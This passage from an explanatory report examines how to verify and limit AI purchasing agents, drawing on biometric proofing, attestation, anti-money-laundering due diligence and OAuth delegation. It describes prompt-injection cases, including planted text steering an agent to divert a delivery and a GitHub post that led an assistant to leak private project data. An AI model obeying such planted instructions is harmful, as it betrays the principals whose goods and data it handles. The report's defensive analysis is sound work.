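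Their comparison of instructions is more useful than the totals. They measured detection by the chance that a detector would find a random attack more suspicious than a random genuine session. That chance was 87.8% while people held still and 98.8% across all the instructions. But against one of the tools, asking people to cover part of the face lowered it from 91.0% to 84.0%. The tool had a feature for handling objects in front of a face, which may explain the drop, although the researchers didn't test it with the feature off. This was also only one of eight such comparisons, so the drop could be partly due to chance. Earlier work had found this kind of instruction effective against older tools. An issuer that chose its instructions then and never retested them could now be using one that helps the attacker.

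Attack sessions also took about a second longer to follow the instructions. That delay helps reveal attacks for now, but it comes partly from the time the attacker's computer needs to draw the face, and faster computers will shorten it. A convincing face in live video was also once hard to fake, but a consumer graphics card can now produce one. An issuer should prefer evidence that the attacker can't generate, such as the signed data in an electronic passport, because no face-swap tool can produce the issuing state's signature. This data doesn't protect against a thief who holds the passport, so the issuer still needs a second kind of evidence, such as a code posted to the owner's address.

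Tests have begun to cover injection attacks. In October 2026, Burt reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia's injection detector had stopped every attack the laboratory BixeLab tried. That is better than the age-check study would suggest, but how much better depends on the number and variety of attacks. A product that let 1% of attacks through would still stop 300 in a row about one time in twenty. In the European Union, officially supervised providers of electronic signatures and similar services (qualified trust service providers, or QTSPs) have until the end of 2026 to have their biometric systems tested against both presentation and injection attacks (Singal, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, 2026). DHS is extending its trials to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery,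 *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, 2026).

### The controls in SP 800-63A-4

The 2025 edition of NIST's proofing rules treats injection as a separate threat, listing it apart from identity theft and forged documents in *Threats and Security Considerations*. For presentation attacks, NIST requires remote systems to accept fewer than 7% of impostor attacks, measured under ISO/IEC 30107-3. This limit is lenient. At exactly 7%, 350 of the 5,000 attackers above would pass on the first try, and an attacker with 50 independent tries would have a 97% chance of passing at least once.

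For injected and forged media, the rules prescribe controls and set no maximum error rate. An issuer that proofs people remotely must:

- look for signs that the video doesn't come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera, a program imitating a phone, or a phone with its built-in protections removed;
- analyse all the pictures and video it receives for signs of forgery;
- test its automated analysis on both forged and genuine media, and let organisations that rely on its credentials see which forgeries it tried and how many it missed;
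- use only encrypted connections on which it can verify the other end.

The issuer must also train staff who attend by video to spot manipulated images, and have them make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of her face. The experiment with face coverings is a reason to keep testing such requests. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, that the issuer authenticate the camera or obtain device attestation. It also acknowledges that live capture and presentation attack detection cannot deal with every attack of this kind.

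The rule about disclosing missed forgeries would be worth copying for agents. A credential would be more useful to a supplier if its issuer had to publish which attacks on enrolment it had tried and how many had succeeded. The NIST evaluation and the face-covering result both suggest that any such list would become outdated, so it would need a date.

### Attestation when the operator owns the machine

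Attestation is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of what software is running on a machine. When the purchasing agent's software loads, the server's processor computes a short fingerprint of the code. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that should never leave the chip, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The supplier, or an issuer acting for it, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

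An attested agent is harder to imitate than a face on a video, because the impostor needs a signature from a genuine chip. The weak point is again a connection behind the trusted component. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected areas of server processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three target the connection between the processor and its memory, outside the chip whose signature the supplier relies on. The equipment cost about 50 dollars for Battering RAM and around 1,000 dollars or less for each of the other two. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can falsely attest that approved software is running on a protected machine. Intel and AMD responded that their protections were not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the hardware.

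That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about intruders on the network. The laptop supplier, however, wants evidence about a machine that belongs to the other side, and the operator is the person best placed to open its case. If the purchasing agent runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, neither the firm nor its software company can easily reach the memory, so the attestation remains fairly strong evidence. If a dishonest operator runs it on a machine in a back office, the attestation may be worth little more than the operator's word. A credential would therefore need to state where the hardware is and who has physical access to it, and someone other than the operator would need to vouch for both.

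Failures of liveness tests and attestation keys also spread differently. A liveness test that accepts 2% of attacks fails on one applicant at a time, and the attacker has to try again for the next. One stolen attestation key can sign for any number of agents that don't exist, and every signature will verify until the manufacturer revokes the key and counterparties learn of it. Limiting attempts doesn't help, because the first one works. The supplier could instead limit how much it risks on one key, for example by capping the total credit it gives to agents on the same machine.

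Even honest attestation leaves authorization and prompt injection untouched, because the fingerprint shows only which program loaded.

### Is prompt injection a presentation attack?

SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST, proposes treating prompt injection as the equivalent of a presentation attack. Biometric engineers expect hostile input and don't rely on any single control to stop it. SpruceID wants agents built the same way. If planted text takes over an agent's reasoning, limits on its authority should still restrict what it can do, monitoring should flag odd behavior, and signed logs should connect each act to a responsible party. SpruceID sells the credentials and digital wallets that such a design would use, so the comparison needs to be tested on its merits.

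Despite its name, prompt injection is more like a mask held up to a camera than an injected video. The hostile text arrives through the agent's ordinary reading, just as the mask arrives through the lens, so a secure connection to the web page doesn't keep it out. SpruceID blurs this distinction by describing ISO/IEC 30107 as covering injection attacks as well as spoofing, whereas Ngan and colleagues don't count injection as a presentation attack. An engineer who took SpruceID's description literally might expect a test report to cover attacks that nobody had tried.

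Detecting planted text differs from detecting liveness because the correct answer can depend on who wrote the text and what the firm wants. A liveness test checks whether a live person is there, and a mask differs physically from a face. Planted text has no such physical difference from other text on a page. "Deliver to the rear entrance" may be a helpful note from the carrier or an attempt to steal the laptops, and a detector that sees only the words cannot always tell which. Researchers could still measure errors on a fixed set of hostile and harmless pages, as NIST did with faces, but the correct answer for many pages would change with the principal.

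The agent also faces the test far more often than its owner, who proves she is present once, at enrolment. Her agent may read fifty pages to place one order. Suppose a detector missed 2% of hostile pages and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If all fifty pages were hostile, at least one would get through 64% of the time, as with the fifty tries above. If all fifty were harmless, the detector would raise at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Error rates that an issuer might tolerate at enrolment would make a purchasing agent nearly unusable, unless each false alarm caused very little disruption.

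Limits on retries also work poorly against attacks on agents. An issuer can count how often somebody has tried to enrol under the owner's name, but nobody sees the failed attempts of an attacker who plants text on a web page, because the attacker can rehearse against their own copy of a widely used agent. They can then publish the version that works and wait for other people's agents to read it.

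SpruceID calls limits on authority, cryptographic identity and audit logs "functional analogs" of presentation attack detection, although none of them detects hostile input. A limit on authority reduces the damage after detection has failed, much as a bank might cap transfers from a newly opened account. It is more valuable than a detector because it works against attacks nobody has seen before, but only if it restricts what the attacker wants. In the laptop case, a spending cap of 40,000 euros wouldn't help, because an order diverted to a stranger's warehouse still costs 38,000. Allowing delivery only to addresses the firm has registered in advance would stop the theft, provided the agent cannot change the list and the second agent, which sends the delivery address, must follow the same rule.

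The audit log also doesn't identify who planted the text in a successful prompt injection. The signatures trace the order only to the purchasing agent and then to the firm. The supplier therefore knows whom to bill, and the firm learns that its own agent sent the laptops away. Finding the attacker would require a record of what the agent had read before it placed the order, which a signature on the order doesn't provide.

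## What does customer due diligence teach?

Identity proofing ends with a named person. But the laptop supplier's debtor is a company, and a company's papers can name a director who takes orders from somebody else. Banks face this problem whenever a company opens an account. They must find out who owns or controls the company and then monitor what it does, a duty known as customer due diligence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, sets the international standard. Its *Recommendations* (2012), last amended in June 2026, underlie the law in nearly every country.

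### What a bank has to do

When the laptop firm opens an account, its bank works through four steps:

1. **Identify the customer.** The bank takes the firm's name, legal form and address and verifies them against a source that the firm doesn't control, such as the company register. It also checks who is opening the account and whether the firm authorized her.
2. **Find the beneficial owner.** This is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the firm. The bank has to take reasonable steps to verify who that is.
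3. **Learn the purpose.** The firm might explain that it will pay nine salaries and buy office equipment.
4. **Keep watching.** The bank compares payments with the stated purpose and updates its records. One payment of 38,000 euros for laptops fits the purpose, but twenty in a month would not.

A bank that cannot complete these steps has to turn the firm away and consider reporting it to the authorities. The effort should match the risk, so a company owned through other companies in three countries gets more scrutiny than a village dental practice. Since February 2025, FATF has required countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

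Identity proofing has no counterpart to the last two steps, and they would be useful for agents. A thief with the purchasing agent's key can sign valid orders, but those orders would soon look wrong to someone who knew what the agent was for.

### Ownership and control

A bank applies FATF's tests for a company's beneficial owner in a fixed order. It first looks for people with a controlling share of the company, which many countries set at 25%. If it finds none, or doubts that the owners are in charge, it looks for people who control the company in other ways, for example through a right to appoint directors. If it still finds no one, it records the senior manager.

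Percentages can mislead when one company owns another. Suppose an investor owns 60% of company A, which owns 40% of company B. Her indirect share of B is

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, or 24%.

A bank that only multiplied her 60% of A by A's 40% of B would get 24%, which is below the threshold, and would leave her off its list of B's beneficial owners. But her 60% lets her choose A's directors, who decide how A votes its shares in B, so she controls the votes of the whole 40%. A's other shareholders have a 16% interest in B's profits and no say in its decisions.

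Whether 40% is enough to run B depends on who holds the rest. If the other 60% belongs to small investors who use only half their votes, she controls 40 of the 70 votes cast, or 57%. If a single rival holds the 60%, that rival can always outvote her. Multiplying stakes can also overstate influence. Someone with 45% of A, where A owns 60% of B, has 27% of B on paper but may have no influence, because the holder of the other 55% of A can outvote him. The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, covers the investor's case by counting anyone who controls a company that holds 25% or more of another.

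### Who controls an agent?

Nobody holds shares in a purchasing agent, so only the control test applies. That test is hard to apply when different parties run the agent, pay for its purchases and instruct it. Suppose the software company runs the agent and holds its key, a parent company pays the laptop firm's invoices, and a freelance office manager requests the laptops. The parent company may never see the order. The freelancer may have permission to spend only 5,000 euros. The software company could stop or rewrite the order, but it runs the same service for a thousand clients and has no stake in what they buy.

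Control over an agent could mean the power to make it act, or to stop it, without anyone else's consent. The software company and the freelancer both have some of that power. The parent company has it only if it can block the purchase before the agent commits to it. But the supplier's claim is against the laptop firm, in whose name the agent ordered. A credential should separately list the principal, the operator and whoever may instruct the agent, because the party that could have prevented the order may not owe the money.

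Whoever controls the software company closely resembles the investor with 60% of company A. That person owns no part of the laptop firm but could redirect the purchases of all thousand clients, and a check that stopped at the principal would not identify them. FATF's last resort, which is to list a manager when the bank finds nobody else, is also worth copying so that the record always names a person at both the firm and its operator. That manager may know very little, but the supplier would at least have someone to call.

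### Global Shell Games

Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* tested in a field experiment whether corporate service providers, which form companies and sell them to clients, follow the rules about company ownership. If a provider doesn't check who its client is, the police will struggle to find the company's owner later. The researchers invented 21 consultants and emailed almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 jurisdictions in their names. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. He asked how much it would cost and which identity documents he would have to send. If a reply didn't mention documents, the researchers asked again. They randomly varied the consultants' nationalities and the emails' wording, so that some emails looked harmless and others suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

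*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first round, from 2010–11, with a second round of about 5,400 approaches in 2020–21. The published percentages for the second round add up to slightly more than 100.

| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Provider refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
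| Provider required certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Provider accepted an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Provider required no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the providers that replied in the first round, 22% offered a company without requiring any identification. In the second round, about 26% did. At the second-round rate, a customer would need to approach ten providers on average to get such an offer. Approaching 22 would give a 90% chance of at least one offer if the answers were independent.

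Compliance may not have fallen, because the second round used a more thorough search for providers and the industry had changed. But a decade of new ownership rules brought no visible improvement. The experiment also recorded only what providers said they would require. Some might have asked for a passport before finishing the job, so the true share of untraceable companies could be lower.

Providers in rich countries did worst. To be offered an anonymous company, a customer had to approach about 10 providers in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore centres. In the United States, 274 of 660 replies offered a company without requiring identification. Offshore centres had been under pressure to tighten their laws, and Findley and colleagues found that compliance in 2010 was better where laws were stricter. They call the relationship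 relatively strong, although it explains only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions.

Providers also treated risky and harmless customers much alike. Sharman (2014), in an article also titled *Global Shell Games*, notes that they did become wary when emails hinted at terrorist financing, or when emails to American providers falsely claimed that the tax authority enforced the ownership rules. According to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), both kinds of email reduced offers of anonymous companies but also reduced compliant replies, so nervous providers mostly backed away instead of asking for documents. Mentioning international law made no significant difference overall, though Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in tax havens responded to it.

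Banks did little better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks barely distinguished companies that suggested corruption or terrorist financing from innocuous ones. They were just as indifferent to how much money the companies offered to bring, which is hard to explain if they were weighing risk against profit. The researchers suspect the banks were following habit and routine.

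A fraudster who wanted an agent credential could shop around in the same way. A supplier that accepts credentials from thirty issuers gets roughly the protection that the laxest issuer's checks provide.

### Straw owners and straw principals

Even a provider that insists on a certified passport can fail to find the real owner. A straw owner lends their name to a company that somebody else controls, and a money mule does the same with a bank account. Both pass identification because their documents are genuine. In 2022, FATF added definitions of nominee shareholders and directors, and of the people who instruct them. Companies with hidden owners are often used in serious crime. Of 213 cases of grand corruption in a 2011 study that Sharman cites, 150 involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

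An agent could have a straw principal, a person who lends their name to an agent that someone else controls. A student might accept 300 euros to enrol a purchasing agent in his own name and give a stranger the key. His passport is real, he passes the liveness check, and the credential truthfully names him as principal. The stranger then orders laptops for 38,000 euros on thirty days' credit and disappears with them. Better identity proofing wouldn't have stopped this, because the issuer identified the student correctly.

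The third and fourth steps of due diligence are more likely to detect a straw principal. A student with no business has no obvious reason to buy forty laptops, and an issuer might notice that twelve unrelated principals all send their goods to one warehouse. The supplier can also protect itself with an ordinary credit check. Straw principals seldom have much money, and even if the credential is good, a supplier shouldn't extend 38,000 euros of credit to someone who could never repay it.

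### Cost and yield

Nobody can measure laundered money directly, so estimates of how well the rules work are rough. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. The policy researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. The rules may also deter a considerable amount of crime, which these figures leave out. Still, Findley and colleagues report that FATF's own executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke in 2019 of "a 100% failure rate" in the measures banks are supposed to take. He complained that checks often became box-ticking.

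Customer due diligence also burdens lawful customers. In the shell company experiment, harmless consultants were refused about as often as suspicious ones. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with financial services, more often delays and extra paperwork than closed accounts. FATF has since revised its standards to focus measures on the charities actually at risk. An issuer of agent credentials that refused every unfamiliar agent would repeat the banks' mistake of burdening lawful customers, and small firms with unusual software would probably suffer most.

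### The American retreat

The argument about cost has largely prevailed in the United States. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a national register of beneficial owners for investigators. The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, exempted American companies in March 2025. A final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies that report must still name their foreign owners, but Randall puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9% (*FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, 2026).

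The Act itself remains in force. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it. On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the exemption, which they call a repeal by rulemaking, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The Treasury defends the rule as relief for small businesses.

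Until February 2026, American banks had to identify a company's owners every time it opened an account. They now have to do so on only three occasions, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026): when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

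A register is only as reliable as its entries. Britain's public register long accepted whatever companies declared, and Findley and colleagues found one owner listed as Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another as Mr XXXXXX. Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025. A registry of agents would inherit these gaps, because it could link the purchasing agent to a company whose ownership is not reliably recorded.

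### Know your agent

Several groups now propose checking agents much as banks check customers, an approach called "know your agent". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) divides the work into five checks. The table shows how each check would apply to the laptop order, alongside the closest duty of a bank.

| Check | What the supplier would want to know | Nearest duty of a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | Identify the customer |
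| Capability | Which model and tools does it use, and how did anyone test them? | None |
| Authority | May it spend 38,000 euros with a new supplier? | Check that whoever opens the account may act for the company |
| Provenance | Which instruction and which data led to this order? | Scrutinise transactions |
| Recourse | Who can stop the order, and what remedy exists if it goes wrong? | None |

Gong separates capability from authority because an agent may be able to do things it has no permission to do. The recourse check covers what is missing from the lists from Birch and from Bian. But the identity check does not go as far as due diligence, because a legal person can be a shell company. A supplier giving credit would still have to ask which human controls the company.

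The proposals differ on who should check agents. Gong assigns this to the firms that deal with them. Hadfield and colleagues propose a third-party registry where counterparties could look up each agent's profile, including its model, principal and authority. Gordon reported that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa have begun work on a shared framework for recognising trusted agents.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the work of assessing an agent to whoever deploys it. It treats know your agent as a check on identity and authority, and proposes a separate profile for reliability. The profile has four parts: how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may take and what controls restrain it. At level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without testing the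 agent. At level 2 it tests its own agent, and at level 3 an independent assessor does. If the parts have different levels, the lowest becomes the headline level, so a strong test of one part can't hide a weak test of another. A supplier dealing with a stranger should give little weight to anything below level 3, since the stranger has an incentive to describe its own agent favourably.

Voluntary registration has produced poor records so far. Gong cites research on ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries, which found that many entries were placeholders with no active agent. Customer due diligence is required by law, yet a quarter of the company providers who replied still asked for nothing. US bank regulators left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

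### When to check again

A bank may go years without re-examining a quiet company, but an agent can change overnight, so Hsu and colleagues give each profile an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early. The list ordinarily includes a new owner, a new field of work, more consequential actions, the loss of a critical control, new routes for delegation, and a change of model that could alter tested behavior. In their two worked examples, the profile lasts at most a month.

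Repeating every check after every change would be wasteful. If the laptop firm's operator replaces the model, someone should retest the agent's behavior, because it may start to misread requests. Nobody needs to see the owner's passport again, because the same company still owes the money. A new tool should prompt a closer review of what the agent is authorized to do. For instance, a tool that lets the agent edit the firm's list of delivery addresses would defeat the safeguard against diverted goods. A new operator or a change in who controls the firm should prompt a new identity check. In all other cases, it is sensible to follow FinCEN's second occasion and repeat a check when facts cast doubt on earlier information.

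Noticing that an agent's model has been replaced is harder. A bank sees the payments in its customer's account, but an issuer of agent credentials may see nothing after enrolment, and a supplier sees only its own orders. Both rely on the operator to report the change. Payment companies are better placed to notice it because they can compare an agent's purchases across many shops, but they may not know which model the agent runs on.

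The number of agents adds to the difficulty. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. Hsu and colleagues suggest checking such a platform once and letting every agent on it inherit the result. This makes the work manageable, but if the platform's controls are faulty, every profile that depends on them becomes void at once.

### Relying on another firm's check

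FATF lets a bank rely on another firm for the first three steps of due diligence. The other firm must itself be supervised, immediately pass on what it learned, and supply copies of the documents on request. The bank remains responsible if the check was wrong, and it cannot delegate ongoing monitoring.

For agents, reliance would save much repeated work. If the laptop firm's bank identified the owner last year, an issuer could use that result instead of asking her for the same papers, and the supplier could then rely on the issuer. But the supplier would be two steps from the evidence and could see it only if a contract gave it the right. Under FATF's rule, the relying party is responsible for mistakes, which is reasonable for a bank because it can inspect its partners and drop the careless ones. A laptop supplier can't do that for every issuer, so an issuer should accept some liability for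 careless checks. Otherwise the issuer's main incentive to be thorough would be its reputation.

### Tying an agent to a company

A supplier can already use the legal entity identifier (LEI) to establish which company it is dealing with. The LEI is a 20-character code for a single organisation, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to help regulators see which firms owed money to which. GLEIF, a Swiss foundation, oversees the bodies that issue the codes and check applicants against official registers. Firms must renew their entries every year.

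Anyone can copy an LEI, since the codes are public. The verifiable version (vLEI) adds a chain of signed credentials. GLEIF signs a credential for an approved issuer, the issuer signs one for the laptop firm, and the firm can sign others for people who act for it. The firm would sign one more for its purchasing agent, stating the agent's public key and spending limit. The supplier could then follow the signatures back to GLEIF, which it could not do if a fraudster had only typed the firm's name into an order form.

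This would supply much of the missing link between a company and a process on a rented server, but it would do less to identify the company's owner. The LEI system records a parent company only if the parent includes the subsidiary in its consolidated accounts. In the ownership example, A's 40% stake in B would usually not appear, and the investor behind A never would, because the system doesn't record individual owners. A shell company can also get an LEI. The supplier would know which company had ordered the laptops but would still need a credit check, and perhaps the name of a beneficial owner, before shipping them. Only around three million organisations have an LEI, so a small firm would probably have to apply for one first.

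### Would strict checks drive agents elsewhere?

Hadfield and colleagues warn that if agents face too many restrictions on ordinary payments, they may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have few barriers to entry, no built-in identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. An agent could then accumulate money unobserved. Gong explains that the move would be easy because banks require account opening, screening and reviews of who is liable, whereas blockchain services already accept addresses that software controls. The x402 protocol, for example, lets an agent pay for a single database query without opening an account, using stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value.

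The warning is persuasive for small digital purchases, where a full customer check could cost far more than the goods. It applies less well to the laptops, because a supplier who gives credit will want to know the buyer's name whatever the currency. Cryptocurrencies are also partly covered by the rules, because in 2018 and 2019 FATF extended its standards to virtual assets and the businesses that handle them. An agent can hold a wallet without any check, but it will usually need a regulated exchange to turn tokens into euros. The rules would be hardest to apply to agents that never cash out and spend their tokens on computing power instead.

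Hadfield and colleagues consider wider customer checks burdensome and hard to apply evenly. They suggest developers could train models to refuse cryptocurrency dealings unless a human explicitly authorizes them. This could restrain an ordinary firm's agent that strays from its task, but a criminal can retrain a model with public weights. Neither they nor Gong measure how many agents move when checks tighten.

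A small firm that can't get a credential can let its agent log in as an employee and use the supplier's ordinary checkout, which is easier than turning to cryptocurrency. The supplier would then mistake the agent for a person and learn less than it would have from a light check. So full due diligence makes sense for large orders on credit, but an agent buying a box of printer paper with a prepaid card should need little more than a valid key.

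## How is authority passed from a person to an agent?

People who want an agent to act for them often give it one of their own logins. The owner of the laptop firm might paste her password for a supplier's website into the purchasing agent's settings, or give the agent an API key that never expires. This takes a minute and requires nothing of the supplier. But the supplier's log will record the agent's orders as the owner's, even if she never saw them.

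NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes how this practice undermines accountability. A log records which credential someone used, so it identifies the user only if nobody else has that credential. If the laptops disappear, the owner, her agent, or a thief who copied the password could have placed the order recorded in the log. The owner can deny placing it, and the supplier can't prove otherwise. People also often leave API keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that runs under the owner's account on her own computer causes the same confusion, even if she never tells it a password.

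The user also loses control over what the agent may do. Kalyanasundaram points out in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026) that an agent working inside a user's session has all of that user's permissions, however narrow its task. The user can revoke the agent's access only by changing her own password. The other party may also mistake the agent for the user. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal treats it as a physician and shows it a video assessment, which the agent can't process. The physician then overlooks the agent's standard caveat and relies on an incomplete diagnosis.

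NIST expects the problem to be hardest to solve for consumers, because shops have little control over which agents their customers use. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at login credentials for agents that would be tied to their users, but this work was still at an early stage in August. NIST warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

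### Delegating without a password

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published OAuth 2.0 in 2012. The standard lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. South and colleagues use the example of a calendar service that needs to read a traveller's bookings from an airline. The calendar sends the traveller to a login page that the airline trusts. Once she has logged in and agreed, the calendar receives an access token that lets it only read her bookings. She can later cancel the token without changing her password.

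OAuth covers permission but doesn't tell the calendar who the traveller is. OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation completed in 2014, adds an identity token, a signed statement about the person who logged in. The service that signs it is called an OpenID provider. South and colleagues build on both standards to create what they call authenticated delegation. For the laptop order, it would work like this:

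1. The owner logs in to an OpenID provider, which signs an identity token about her, just as it does for everyday logins.
2. She registers the purchasing agent with the provider. The agent gets a token of its own, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can include an address where others can check whether she has revoked it. It also contains references to the other two tokens, such as a digital fingerprint of each.
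4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier, which checks the signatures and fingerprints, compares the order with the permission, and looks for a revocation.

The fingerprints prevent someone from combining the owner's genuine identity token with a different agent's token.

Companies already have software for most of these steps. The owner's own signature is the unusual part. In ordinary OAuth, a server issues the access tokens, so anyone who took over that server could issue tokens for permissions she never gave. Her signature removes this risk, but she needs a private key and a safe place to keep it, which is more than an ordinary login requires. The supplier also has to trust her OpenID provider. Because the design starts from a human user, it needs something like a vLEI credential to connect her to the company.

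South and colleagues also consider verifiable credentials, which an agent can carry and present without depending on a single provider. The agent could show each counterparty only the facts that party needs. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, including renewal and revocation. They expect combinations of verifiable credentials and OpenID Connect to be the most practical.

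A standard called DPoP, for "demonstrating proof of possession", ties an access token to the agent's private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. With each request, the agent signs a short message that includes the web address, the time and a number it uses only once, so the supplier can reject a copy that someone sends later or to a different address. However, this message doesn't cover the contents of the order. To prove a month later that the agent agreed to pay 38,000 euros, the supplier needs the agent's signature on the order as well.

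### Turning instructions into limits

An employee would understand the instruction "buy laptops for the new staff and don't overspend", but a supplier can't check an order against it. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as the files, accounts and tools an agent may use. They recommend starting with resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them, for example with a list of registered delivery addresses, even if someone has used planted text to take over the agent.

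Such rules are tedious to write, and each new system may need its own. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft them from the owner's plain-language instructions, and the owner could then correct and approve the draft. They don't consider the instructions alone reliable enough to be the only control, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts.

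Kalyanasundaram describes a case in which narrower access would have helped. In May 2025, security researchers planted instructions in a public post on the software site GitHub. An AI assistant read the post and copied data out of the user's private projects. With a token limited to the public project, the assistant could not have reached that data, even if it had followed the planted instructions.

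OAuth doesn't guarantee narrow access. The firm buying laptops could issue a token that allows any purchase for a year, which would be little better than a password. With an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a token can include details such as an amount or a supplier instead of a general permission to place orders, though no token can show whether the firm needs the laptops.

### Too many approvals

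An agent can also stop and ask its principal. South and colleagues, for example, suggest requiring approval for anything that no rule allows or forbids. But the principal may start approving requests out of habit. NIST compares this to an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one, though it doesn't measure how people respond to agents. The problem may be even worse with agents, because most of their requests are legitimate and each harmless approval strengthens the habit.

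Suppose the purchasing agent asks the owner for approval 50 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. She would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, and giving each request 30 seconds would take her 25 minutes a day. If the agent asked only about new suppliers, new delivery addresses and orders above 5,000 euros, she might get two requests a day and have time to read them. Harmful orders below the threshold would then go through unseen, so the firm would also need a daily limit to keep their total tolerable. The laptop order would still need her approval, both because it is large and because the supplier is new.

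A careless approval also makes the record misleading, because the log will show that the owner agreed to the order even if she tapped "allow" without reading it. NIST mentions one remedy, approved "flight plans", in which the user agrees to a planned set of actions instead of approving each step. For an agent that runs on a remote server, Kalyanasundaram recommends an OpenID method that requests the user's approval through a separate channel, such as her phone.

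Another risk is that an agent could ask its user for a password, which would bring back the credential sharing that delegation was meant to replace. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools and data, makes this possible by letting an agent ask its user for more input during a task. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

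### Two hops in the laptop order

The firm now gives the purchasing agent authority for one day, and the purchasing agent passes a small part of it to the shipping agent. Each grant is a signed delegation token.

| | Purchase grant | Freight grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The firm's owner | The purchasing agent |
| Given to | The purchasing agent | The shipping agent |
| Permitted actions | Buy office equipment, book freight | Book freight for this order |
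| Spending limit | 40,000 euros | 500 euros |
| Valid | Monday 09:00 to Tuesday 09:00 | Monday 14:10 to 18:00 |
| Delivery addresses | The firm's two offices | The main office |
| May pass authority on | Yes, once | No |

When the shipping agent sends the delivery address, it attaches both grants. The supplier checks the owner's signature on the purchase grant, the purchasing agent's signature on the freight grant, and the shipping agent's signature on the message. It then confirms that the authority shrank:

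- **Actions:** booking freight is one of the actions in the purchase grant.
- **Amount:** 500 ≤ 40,000.
- **Time:** Monday 18:00 is before Tuesday 09:00.
- **Address:** the main office is one of the firm's two offices.

The supplier also has to confirm that the purchase grant allowed the agent to pass on its authority. In the freight grant, the address matters more to the supplier than the 500 euros, which the shipping agent will spend with the carrier. If the freight grant contained only a spending limit, it would not authorise the shipping agent to decide where to send 38,000 euros' worth of laptops.

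These checks don't keep total spending within the limit, and neither does a cap on each copy of an agent. If the purchasing agent signed a grant of 20,000 euros for each of four other agents, every grant would pass the checks, but together they would allow 80,000 euros of spending. Someone therefore has to keep a running total. The simplest option is a server that the firm controls and that suppliers check before accepting an order. A payment network could enforce the limit when money moves, but this supplier gives credit and won't be paid for a month.

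### Cancelling a grant halfway through

Suppose the purchasing agent places the order at 14:05 and signs the freight grant at 14:10, and the owner revokes the purchase grant at 15:00. The freight grant should end too, because it rests on authority that the purchasing agent no longer has. Kalyanasundaram calls for a similar cascade whenever a firm retires an agent, to remove the identities and permissions derived from that agent.

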